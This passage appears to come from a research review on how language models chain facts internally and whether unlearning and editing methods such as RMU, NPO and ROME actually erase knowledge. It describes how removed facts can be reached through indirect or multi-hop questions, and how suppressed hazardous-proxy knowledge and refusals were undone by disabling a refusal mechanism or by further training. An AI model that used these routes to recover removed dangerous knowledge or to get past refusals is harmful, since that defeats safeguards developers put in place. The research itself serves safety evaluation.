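The second fact made the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' explanation, when a model learns in isolation that Martin Odersky created Scala, its early layers process the word "Scala" and retrieve "Odersky", and its later layers pass the name to the output. In a chain from Nadia to Scala to Odersky, the early layers retrieve "Scala", so the later layers have to retrieve "Odersky". They can't do this if they were only trained to pass the name along.

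The researchers supported this by giving the later layers extra training on the unpractised facts, using internal representations in place of words. Accuracy on the failing chains improved substantially, even though the training contained no two-hop answers. Making the early and late layers share weights also worked. Such a model, called a looped transformer, runs its representations through the same layers twice, so a fact it can retrieve on the first pass is available again on the second. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses looping too, which may contribute to its performance on long chains, though OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence.

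This explanation fits the experiments of Balesni and colleagues well. The model couldn't give the birthplace of Russ's spouse, Hay, which it had learned only as a separate fact. It did better with the creator of Nadia's favourite language, Scala, who had probably come up in many indirect ways during ordinary training. The explanation would also account for why forcing the birthplaces into later layers didn't help, if those layers had learned to retrieve them from Hay's written name and not from an internal representation of her. The evidence is still indirect, because ordinary training data is too messy to sort facts into practised and unpractised ones, and the models in both 2026 experiments were tiny by current standards.

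If the explanation holds for large models, famous facts are the most exposed to latent chains. People constantly refer to Stephen King as the author of a novel without first naming the novel's author, so a model has probably had plenty of training in using the fact that he wrote *The Shining* as a second hop. It has probably had little such training with a fact that appears in a single document. An unlearning method may therefore leak more through latent chains when developers test it on celebrities than when they apply it to specialized knowledge.

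### When the model can write

Writing out the steps avoids the problem because it turns a two-hop question into two one-hop questions. Once a model has written "Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984", it can start retrieving the second fact from its first layer, even if that fact has never been part of a chain.

On Yang and colleagues' filtered questions, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could write out the steps, and the gap between countries and years mostly disappeared. When it wrote out the steps, it missed almost none of the questions it had answered latently. Increasing model size also improved performance with written steps much more than it improved latent recall.

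Errors still accumulate when a model writes out its steps, but slowly. If each retrieval succeeds independently with probability $p$, a chain of $n$ hops succeeds with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.95$, that is 90% for two hops and 81% for four. The model's accuracy falls much faster when it doesn't write them out. For example, Gemini drops from 60% on two hops to near chance on four.

When knowledge has been removed from a model, how much writing out the steps helps to recover it depends on which link in the chain was removed. Suppose unlearning has suppressed the answer to "Who wrote *The Shining*?" and someone asks who wrote the book about Jack Torrance. A model that writes out its steps will name the novel and then have to answer the suppressed question. A model that answers without writing the steps might get past the suppression, because its later layers could retrieve Stephen King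 from an internal representation of the novel that unlearning never targeted. So when the chain includes the removed link, a model might conceivably leak more by answering immediately than by reasoning in writing.

The opposite is likely for deductions. To work out the author of *The Shining* from facts about *Carrie*, the model has to find and combine several facts that the question doesn't ask for. Few models could do that in a single pass, but a model that writes out its steps can retrieve the facts one at a time, without using the removed link. A detour such as "Which novelist is married to Tabitha King?" takes only one hop, so the model doesn't need to combine facts in a single pass or write out steps.

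Testing only immediate answers would therefore miss much of what a reasoning model can reach, and testing only written reasoning could miss some chains of facts that the model combines without writing out the steps. Written and unwritten reasoning also need different safeguards, because a company that runs its own model can check written steps for signs that someone is reconstructing removed knowledge, but it has nothing to check when the steps are unwritten.

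## What happens inside a model when it combines facts

A model that completes "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" with "Yoko Ono" may have retrieved John Lennon first and then looked up his wife. In this ordered-hops account, the bridge entity (Lennon) appears in early layers, and later layers use it to retrieve the second fact. In the alternative account, recall and selection, early layers retrieve many related items at once, possibly including Ono, and attention in later layers selects the one that fits the question.

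The two accounts make different predictions about unlearning. If the model has to identify Lennon before it can identify Ono, removing the link from the song to Lennon should stop it from naming her. But if the song's title and the word "spouse" can together evoke Ono directly, the model may still name her.

### Evidence for ordered hops

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge with Patchscopes, a method that uses a model to turn one of its own representations into text. They ran the "Imagine" prompt and copied the representation of one token after one layer. They then ran a second prompt, made up of short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung followed by the letter x, and replaced the x's representation with the copied one. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, they counted Lennon as readable at that token and layer.

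Researchers tested six Llama and Pythia models on questions built from Wikidata, some of which required a model to connect a song's title to its performer (the "bridge") and then to the final answer. They excluded questions that a model could answer without the title or without the words "the performer of". In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, they could read the bridge at the end of the title for 46% of the questions the model answered correctly, starting at about layer 9 on average. They could read the final answer at the prompt's last token for 74% of those questions, starting at layer 13 or 14 on average. The bridge also appeared before the answer in the other five models. The researchers then blocked attention from the last token to the end of the title, seven layers at a time. This test and further readings of the last token detected information passing between the two positions in 78–97% of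 correct answers, mostly in the middle layers.

This order could explain why a model sometimes stores both facts but fails to combine them. If the bridge appears too late, the remaining layers may not hold the second fact. To test this, Biran and colleagues took a representation from a later layer and put it back into an earlier layer at the same token, so that the model could use its early layers a second time. Depending on the model and the token, this "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32–66% of the questions that the model had failed despite storing both facts.

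That range probably overstates how often lateness is to blame. The researchers counted a question as rescued if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. The timing evidence is also mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge became readable later on failed questions than on successful ones, but in the other two it was slightly earlier.

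A readable bridge might also be a by-product that the model doesn't use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this by changing the bridge inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They first built a more interpretable copy of the model, in which 30 million "features" replaced the neurons of the MLP blocks. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. They traced how the features influenced one another and found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin.

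They then checked the path in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. The researchers also inhibited the Texas features and activated the features for California, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". Some other replacements, all of them places that aren't US states, worked only when their features were activated more strongly.

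The swap is the best evidence that a model can use the bridge to find the answer. But the researchers also traced a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path, and the experiment doesn't show how well the shortcut would work alone. They inhibited features by pushing them below zero, which is a stronger change than removing them. A model that had merely lost the link from Dallas to Texas might still answer "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

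### Answers without a visible bridge

A model may use the bridge, or intermediate answer, for one kind of question and skip it for another. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) converted the internal representations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 into ranked lists of words and looked for the bridge in them. When the model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite nearly always appeared in the lists. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared, even though the model could name the director when asked.

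Most questions showed either a strong sign of the bridge or almost none. Whether the bridge appeared was related to the geometry of the model's representations and had little to do with accuracy. For some kinds of question, adding one fixed list of numbers to the cue's initial representation closely approximates the answer's representation at the output stage. The better this approximation was, the less often the bridge appeared ($r^2 = 0.65$).

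The model could have represented the director in a form that the method doesn't detect, although a second reading method and an experiment that altered the representations gave similar results. If the model doesn't represent the director as an intermediate step, removing the link from a film to its director might not stop the model from giving the director's birth year when asked about the film.

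### Many candidates at once

Even when the bridge appears, other candidates may appear with it. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) gives the example of asking for the first letter of the colour of a banana. In the middle layers of Llama 2, "yellow" became active, but so did other colours, such as brown and green. In later layers, the colours became less active and their first letters became more active, with the letters in roughly the same order of strength as the colours had been.

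Shalev and colleagues' main experiment used 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as "What is the calling code of the country where this person was born?" For each type of question, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the scores of all possible final answers from the middle-layer scores of 117 countries. From about two thirds of the way through the layers, the formula explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores on average. They report the same pattern for questions about invented people, so it doesn't depend on the models knowing the right country.

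These results fit parts of both accounts. The countries appear before the calling codes, as the ordered-hops account predicts, but the model seems to carry many countries forward at once. The evidence is only correlational, though, because nobody raised the score of one country to see whether the score of its calling code rose too.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (January 2026) challenged the idea of ordered hops more strongly in *Layer-Order Inversion*, reporting that the final answer can become readable before the bridge. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops. MQuAKE lists every intermediate fact, so the researchers knew which bridges to look for. They focused on questions where a model got both the full chain and every separate fact right. The table gives the results for Llama.

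| Hops in the question | First bridge readable at the subject (average layer) | Final answer readable at the last token (average layer) | Questions on which the final answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On average, the bridge came first in two-hop questions and the final answer came first in four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues call the second pattern layer-order inversion. It also occurred in more than a third of the individual two-hop questions where both items were readable.

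They explain the inversion by noting that the last token can draw on the whole question from the first layers onward. The subject and the relation words might together trigger recall of the final answer before the model has worked out every bridge. Attention in deeper layers would then select the answer from what the earlier layers recalled. On this view, ordered hops are only the most common path for recall, especially in short chains.

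### What an early readable answer does not prove

When Patchscopes reads the earliest layers, it tends to produce random text, which often mentions well-known countries and cities. If the final answer is one of these, it can seem readable in those layers when it isn't. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the continuations most similar to the question. The final answer still came first on four-hop questions in Llama, but by only 0.8 layers with one filter and 0.2 with another, down from 1.4.

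Reading a representation this way can also make it seem that the model computed an answer at an earlier layer than it did. After the researchers put the representation into the second prompt, the model keeps processing it, sometimes through many more layers. An early representation might contain only the information the model needs to work out the answer, which it then does in the second prompt.

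Even a real early answer might have no influence on what the model says. To test for influence, Liu and colleagues ran each question twice, once normally and once with random noise added to the subject. They then copied one activation at a time from the noisy run into the normal run. Its effect at token $i$ and layer $l$ is the drop in the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{IE}(i,l) = P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{patched}}^{(i,l)}.$$

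Changing activations in a normal run reverses the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues, who restored normal activations in a noisy run. In GPT-J, changing early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than changing them at the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, changing early layers at the last few tokens did much less damage than changing them at the subject.

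The two parts of the evidence therefore come from different models. The inversion is clear in Llama, where early activity at the end of the question has little effect. In GPT-J that activity matters more, but the first bridge was still readable earlier than the final answer on four-hop questions, at layer 5.4 compared with 9.5. The test also can't isolate the effect of the early answer, because it replaces everything about the subject that has reached a token. Liu and colleagues describe the early answer as an "intuition-like" signal that can bias the model's choice, but acknowledge that this is still a hypothesis.

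### How close this comes to spreading activation

Shalev and colleagues compare their findings to spreading activation, and the two are similar in that several unmentioned items become active to different degrees and each seems to pass support to its own associates. The main difference is that in the models, where the support goes depends on the question. In Quillian's network, activation from a country would reach its food, neighbours and calling code alike. In the models, the countries' scores predict the scores of calling codes when the question is about calling codes.

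Layer-order inversion fits the theory less well. If activation travelled along a chain of four links, the last item should become active after the first, and usually more weakly. An answer that appears before the bridge must have come some other way, such as through a direct association with the words of the question. This is closer to the compound-cue theory of priming, which requires no intermediate item.

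### What limits the number of hops

Writing out intermediate answers lets a model follow much longer chains, and Ravfogel and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model stores $R$ relations for each of $N$ people, and a question follows $k$ relations in a row, such as the mother of the wife of someone's boss. They describe two transformers with $k$ layers that could answer without writing anything:

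- *Wide layers.* Every layer contains a lookup table of all $N \times R$ facts and uses it to take one hop.
- *Large representations.* The initial representation of each person already contains the answer to every chain that starts there. Its size grows with $R^k$, so with ten relations it must cover 100 chains of two hops or 10,000 chains of four.

The researchers prove that no transformer with both few layers and small representations can answer every such question in a single pass, although they don't determine the exact trade-off between the two extremes. If the model writes each intermediate name, one layer with small representations is enough for any number of hops, because each name lets the model retrieve that person's facts. The proof assumes that the facts are random and that the model never makes a mistake. Real facts have patterns that a model can exploit, so the limits on real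 models are probably looser.

In the wide-layer design, a layer can only look up a fact that it holds, so the model needs a copy of each fact in every layer where a chain might use it. An unlearning method that removes the copy used for direct questions might leave a later one in place.

Ordinary training doesn't reliably create those later copies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that small models fail on new chains when they have learned the second fact only in isolation. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) corrected this by changing the training data. They trained an eight-layer model on invented facts and on two-hop questions that used 95% of them. They also showed the model each fact on its own with a placeholder in front, so that the fact occupied the position of the second hop. The model then learned to combine the other 5%, which had never appeared in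 a two-hop question. This failed if only those held-out facts had the placeholder, or if the researchers left out the two-hop examples.

The form in which the bridge reaches the second hop also matters. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small looped models, whose layers run twice. Standard designs answered at most 1.2% of questions whose bridge had never served as a bridge in training. Zhang and Chen then built a model that converts its prediction after the first pass into the representation of an ordinary word and feeds that to the second pass. When they trained it only to predict final answers, it answered these questions almost perfectly. When they passed on the bridge as an unconverted internal representation, accuracy was 3% or less, although the first pass still identified the right bridge at least 99.9% of the time.

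Language models learn to predict every word, not just answers to questions. When Zhang and Chen trained the same design that way, accuracy rose to an average peak of 78% and then fell to 49%. The model still recalled all the single facts, and in nearly every run it found most of the bridges. Supplying the correct bridge raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The second hop had stopped working for these questions, and the researchers couldn't determine why. A chain can therefore fail for reasons other than a late bridge, and the presence of the bridge inside a model doesn't guarantee that the model can use it.

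These training experiments all used tiny models and artificial languages. GPT-6 Astra can follow chains of several facts without writing them out, so any limits on current models are evidently less strict.

### Shortcuts that no document contains

A model can also be trained to answer a chained question without performing a second hop. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, observed that a model may learn a name both as an answer and as a cue without connecting the two. Their remedy, the identity bridge, trains the model to repeat the name of each bridge entity, which is the entity that links two facts. Models trained this way could answer two-hop questions after seeing only single facts.

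In the earlier example, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. A model that learns these facts and also learns to repeat "Hay" will raise the scores of both "Hay" and "Showing" when given "Hay". It also raises the score of "Hay" when given "Russ". Because training favours simple weights that reuse the same patterns, the model starts to process "Russ" much like "Hay" and raises the score of "Showing" too. The words "born in" then select the city over the spouse. Lin and colleagues prove that this happens in a very simple one-layer model, and that the same model gets the chain wrong without the repetition training.

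The model forms a direct association between Russ and Showing, although no training text mentions them together. In effect, the association spreads during training, so answering the question later takes only one hop. Filters that exclude shortcuts by checking whether two names ever appear in the same document would miss this kind of shortcut.

Lin and colleagues found signs of the same process in ordinary language models. They trained the models further on single facts, then used prompts that left out the first relation. For example, they asked in which city a novel, rather than its author, was born. When the extra training enabled a model to answer the full two-hop question, the right city also became much more probable after the shortened prompt.

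The identity bridge can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy was almost perfect when each subject had one possible chain, but it fell steadily as the number of chains rose to nine. In their more complex setting, Venuto and Venuto found that the method didn't work at all without two-hop examples. The large models that Balesni and colleagues trained on facts about Russ and Hay could surely repeat a name already, but they still couldn't identify the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

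### When a removed link can be bypassed

In its strict form, ordered hops predicts that a removed link can't be bypassed. If a model has lost every trace of the link from Dallas to Texas, it can't find Texas, so it can't reach Austin. The question about Jack Torrance fits this prediction if the model can answer it only by using a copy of the removed fact in later layers, because the link is then still in the model and a more thorough method could remove it.

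Recall and selection does predict a bypass, because the words of the question can support the final answer without the bridge. Liu and colleagues write the probability of the answer $y$ to a question $x$ as a sum over the different paths $\pi$ that recall might take:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(y \mid \pi, x).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the path through Texas has a weight of 0.8 and gives "Austin" 90% of the time, while the direct association has a weight of 0.2 and gives "Austin" 50% of the time. The total probability of "Austin" is $0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82$. If unlearning disables only the path through Texas, 0.10 remains. "Austin" could still be the most probable answer if the rest of the probability is spread over many cities, but not if most of it goes to one city, such as Houston.

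A bypass therefore depends on three conditions. The model must have formed a shortcut before the removal, either from texts that mention both the first cue and the answer or through the kind of learning that Lin and colleagues describe. Unlearning must leave that shortcut largely intact, and the remaining shortcut must be strong enough for the answer to outrank the alternatives. The experiments suggest that these conditions hold only for some kinds of question, since the same model can go through the bridge for one kind and skip it for another.

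Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Yao and colleagues in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after the first fact was removed. Recall and selection predicts this result, but incomplete removal would also produce it. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to remove the first fact, confirm that the bridge no longer appears inside the model, and then insert a different bridge, as Lindsey and colleagues did with California. If the answer stayed the same, the model would be using a route that doesn't depend on the bridge.

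Neither account says much about deductions, because every question in these experiments spells out the chain for the model to follow.

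## What removing a fact does to the link between cue and content

If a model stops answering "Who wrote *The Shining*?", unlearning may have weakened only the link from the novel to Stephen King, or it may have made King harder to retrieve from any cue. The direct question can't distinguish these cases, but an indirect question might still elicit his name in the first case and not in the second. Psychologists have the same problem when people forget something, so they test the forgotten item with a new cue.

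### Testing a forgotten item with a new cue

Recalling one item can make people forget related ones. Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork showed this in 1994. Volunteers studied pairs such as "fruit–orange" and "fruit–banana", then practised retrieving half of the items in some categories. On a later test, they recalled about 74% of the practised items but only 38% of the unpractised items from the same categories, compared with 49% of items from categories they hadn't practised at all.

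Practising "orange" might have weakened the association from "fruit" to "banana" ($S_{ji}$ in ACT-R's equation), or it might have made "banana" itself less available (a lower base level, $B_i$). Only a lower base level would make "banana" harder to recall from a cue unrelated to fruit.

Anderson and Barbara Spellman tested this in 1995 with overlapping categories. Volunteers studied pairs such as "red–blood", "red–tomato" and "food–strawberry", and some of them practised retrieving "blood" from "red". These volunteers later had more trouble recalling "tomato" from "red", as expected, but also "strawberry" from "food", a cue they had not practised. Strawberries are red, so Anderson and Spellman concluded that retrieving "blood" had inhibited other red things in memory, whatever the cue.

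In 2001, Anderson and Collin Green studied deliberate forgetting. Volunteers learned word pairs such as "ordeal–roach". They then saw the first word of some pairs up to 16 times and had to keep the second word out of mind. Afterwards they recalled fewer of these second words than of those from pairs they had not seen since learning them. They also recalled fewer when given a new cue, such as "insect" and the letter r for "roach".

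Other researchers have had mixed success reproducing these results. Williams and Zacks failed to reproduce the "strawberry" finding in 2001, and Camp, Pecher and Schmidt found no forgetting with independent cues in 2007. Bulevich and colleagues failed to reproduce deliberate forgetting in 2006. In 2021, Stramaccia and colleagues combined 25 studies of deliberate forgetting and found a small average effect of 0.28 standard deviations in healthy people. The forgetting is probably real, but there is weaker evidence that it affects the memory itself and not just one link to it.

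Camp and colleagues also questioned whether the new cues were independent. Someone who sees "insect" might think back to the list, remember "ordeal", and use that to search for "roach". If so, the experimenter has unknowingly tested the old cue again.

With language models, the Jack Torrance question has the same flaw, because answering it relies on *The Shining*. An independent cue has to avoid both the unlearning data and the original link, as the question about Tabitha King's husband does. The original model must also have been able to answer that question, and the unlearned model must still answer similar questions about other novelists.

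If a model passes this test, unlearning has not removed Stephen King from its memory. Finding out whether the link from *The Shining* to him is gone or merely suppressed requires a different kind of test.

### What the main methods change

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ to make each continuation $y$ of a text $x$ more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse for the forget set $F$, by minimizing

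$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

If $x$ is "Who wrote *The Shining*?" and $y$ is "Stephen King", each training step makes that answer less probable. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the training never reaches a natural end and can eventually ruin the model. Developers therefore usually add a second term for the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write this combination, called gradient difference, as

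$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where both terms on the right are ordinary training losses and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retained knowledge gets.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces the damage by slowing down as the answer becomes less probable. It compares the current model with the original one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

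The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the pressure fades. With $\beta = 1$, once the answer is 100 times less probable than it was originally, the pressure is about 2% of what gradient ascent would apply.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the answers and targets the model's internal representations. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the representation of a text at one chosen layer, $u$ a random direction that stays fixed during training, and $R$ the retain set. RMU minimizes

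$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x) \rVert^2.$$

RMU moves the model's representation of text about the unwanted subject towards a random vector of length $c$, while keeping its representation of other text close to the original. The later layers then receive little usable information about the subject. But RMU usually changes the weights of only a few layers, so whatever the later layers store is still there.

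Editing a located fact replaces one answer with another. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues developed alongside causal tracing. It treats a weight matrix $W$ in one MLP block as a store that turns a key $k_*$, computed from the subject's name, into a value that carries the subject's attributes. ROME finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new answer, then makes the smallest change to the matrix, in terms of its effect on other keys, that satisfies

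$$\hat{W} k_* = v_*.$$

*CaKE* (2025) describes the effect of an edit as replacing the subject's representation $e$ with $e + \Delta e$, from which later layers extract the new answer. A developer could remove a fact this way by making the new answer wrong or empty.

| Method | What it changes | Cues it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Makes the answer less probable | Questions or texts in the forget set |
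| NPO | The same, with fading pressure | Questions or texts in the forget set |
| RMU | Disrupts the internal representation | Any text on the unwanted subject |
| ROME | Replaces what one MLP block adds to the subject's name | Short statements that name the subject |

Gradient ascent and NPO don't specify what should happen with other cues. Training can make "Stephen" improbable after a question about *The Shining* by reducing the support it gets from the novel's title, increasing the support for rival names, or lowering its score in every context. Lowering it everywhere would also block the detour through Tabitha King, but the model would then fail other questions about Stephen King. If the retain set includes such questions, it pushes training towards a change that affects only questions about the novel and leaves the detour open.

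RMU may generalize better across cues because it targets a whole subject. Deeb and Roger found that RMU worked better than gradient difference when the unlearning texts were related to the test questions but didn't necessarily contain the same facts. Some newer methods include connected facts in training.

### Edited facts in chained questions

Editing a fact makes it easier to study the effect on other questions, because researchers know what the new answers should be. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) built chains of two to four facts and changed one or more in each. One example made the engineer James Watt, who worked for the University of Glasgow, the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moved the university's headquarters to Beijing. When asked which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered in, the model should then answer "Beijing" instead of "Emeryville", where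 Pixar is based.

The table gives the results for GPT-J. MEMIT is an extension of ROME that spreads each edit over several layers.

| | Edited facts recalled directly | Multi-hop questions, immediate answer | Multi-hop questions, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | n/a | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

These scores are generous, since Zhong and colleagues asked each question in three phrasings and counted it as correct if any one answer was right. Results were even worse for real updates, such as a new British prime minister. On these, ROME's edits succeeded on every direct question, but the model answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions without written steps, down from 34.3% before editing. Accuracy improved when the model wrote out the steps, presumably because it could then use the edited fact from the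 cue used to train the edit, but it didn't return to its original level.

A model is scored as failing whether it gives the old answer, a new wrong answer or nonsense, so these failures don't show that the old knowledge has come back.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a test set that checks models' answers for six consequences of an edit. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should name that sibling when asked for the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, his full name. It should do the same when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, a chain that ends in the edited link. It should also be able to give the sibling's profession, which takes a chain that begins with the edited link. Its answer about who Prince's mother is should not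 change.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that worked on the direct question, and only test questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting, but much less well to chains. After ROME edits, GPT-2 got about 38% of both kinds of chain right. ROME's edits to GPT-J produced the right logical consequences 53.8% of the time for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% of the time for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have more connected facts that need to change.

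The researchers then examined 200 failures after ROME edits in each of three models:

| Model | Old answer | No answer | Other wrong answer or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

The old answer came back in about a quarter of the failures. In the rest, the edit seems to have disrupted the model's answer without installing the new one. The old answer's share of failures is probably higher for chains alone, because the sample also included questions whose answers should have stayed the same, such as the name of Prince's mother, and on those the old answer counts as a success.

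### Why the old answer sometimes survives

When the old answer does survive, the model may be using an unedited copy of the fact. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, give the example of a model edited to change Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. It answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship.

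The researchers traced the difference in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. ROME edits the early MLP blocks at the word "Spain", but in the Picasso question the model has to work out Spain first. Across two-hop questions of this kind, information about the unstated bridge (here, Spain) was strongest at the last token around layers 15 to 17, and information about the final answer peaked around layers 21 to 24. When the researchers reduced the bridge information in the middle layers, the right answer became less probable, and MLP blocks in layers 17 to 21 contributed less to it. So the model was retrieving the second fact from later layers than those ROME had edited.

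This directly supports the idea that a removed fact can survive as a later copy. Editing also worked particularly badly in Yang and colleagues' experiments when the edited fact involved an unstated intermediate item. But a surviving copy can't explain most of the failures in RippleEdits, because the old answer didn't come back in those cases.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, describe another way for a chain to fail. They edited a model to change the fashion designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, then asked for the capital and currency of his home country. The model answered "China" to both because the new fact had become so dominant that the model stopped at the first hop. Edits could also change facts they weren't meant to. After the researchers taught a model that Intel had created a certain computer component,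 it also named Intel as the creator of Windows Server. They suggest that edits may add a strong new signal without altering the stored fact, which would be closer to suppressing the fact than erasing it.

In the experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, Yao and colleagues removed words from the question but left the first fact in the model, so the result isn't evidence about unlearning. They deleted the part of the question that asks for the first hop and kept the first cue and the second relation, which leaves something like "The official currency of Thierry Mugler is". GPT-2 and TinyLlama could still give the right answer, although the paper illustrates this with only one case. The effect was much weaker in a model with further training to follow instructions.

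The result suggests that the first cue and the second relation can sometimes produce the answer together, as the recall-and-selection account predicts. It doesn't show that the model could answer without the first fact, because that fact was still in the weights and the model could have used it even though the prompt didn't ask for it. Yao and colleagues also found that multi-hop questions reused most of the components involved in the first hop, so removing the fact might well have prevented the model from reaching the answer.

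None of these chained questions tests an independent cue, because each leads back to the original one. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records leads to Prince, and a question about Picasso's country leads to Spain, just as someone in a memory experiment might get from "insect" back to "ordeal". These questions test whether an edit reaches every copy of a link, but not whether the old content is available by a separate route.

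### Whether the knowledge is still in the weights

To find out whether unlearning erases a link, researchers have to look beyond what the model currently answers. Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the original model and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the answer only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

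which means that the new weights carry no information about it. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it indirectly. They tried to remove unrelated facts from a model, then trained it on some of those facts and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so any improvement on the remaining facts must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

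The test covered gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. It mainly used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the facts included the years of historical events, general exam questions and questions related to hazardous knowledge. For knowledge from the model's original training, extra training on some of the facts brought accuracy on the rest back to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same extra training, which shows that most of the knowledge had been suppressed rather than erased.

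The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on questions with four options. A model with no knowledge would score 25% by guessing, which is already 36% of the original accuracy. A model that recovers to 88% of the original accuracy scores about 62%, which is still 81% of the way from guessing to the original score.

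The exception was a set of randomly generated birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly before removing them. When they had removed the birthdays with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, extra training brought accuracy back to less than 35% of the original level. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same training, so there was little sign of surviving knowledge. RMU left much more of the knowledge recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that teaching a finished model new facts makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They tested only one such set, but the result suggests that experiments with invented people and families may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts from the original training.

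Failing to recover knowledge doesn't prove that it was erased either. If unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. To check that their test could detect well-hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model that stored birthdays in its earlier layers and suppressed only some of them in its later layers. Its accuracy on the suppressed birthdays rose from 35% to 83% in the test.

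Experiments from August 2026 show that the result can depend heavily on the test. A researcher tested six versions of Llama 3, each changed by a different unlearning method, on multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The original model had answered 73.2% correctly. Unlearning might have only taught the models to refuse, but the researcher could test this properly in just one version, made with a variant of RMU. Disabling that version's refusal mechanism reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not restore its biology knowledge. The data were inconsistent with an improvement of more than 1.4 percentage points.

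That result rules out refusal as the main explanation for this version, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. When the researcher cancelled a different internal pattern associated with the unlearned subject, the same version recovered 61% of its lost accuracy. Further training on unrelated material also raised its score, from 34.0% to 57.8%. The same kind of training raised the standard RMU version's score from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original. These results fit how RMU works, since it disrupts a representation in one layer and leaves later layers intact.

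The other versions are harder to interpret. The version trained to say that it doesn't know improved by only 5 points after the unrelated training, but it had also lost much of its general knowledge. The gradient-difference version improved by 28 points on biology and 30 points on a general exam, so it may simply have recovered the ability to answer questions. The NPO version produced incoherent text even when its multiple-choice score rose.

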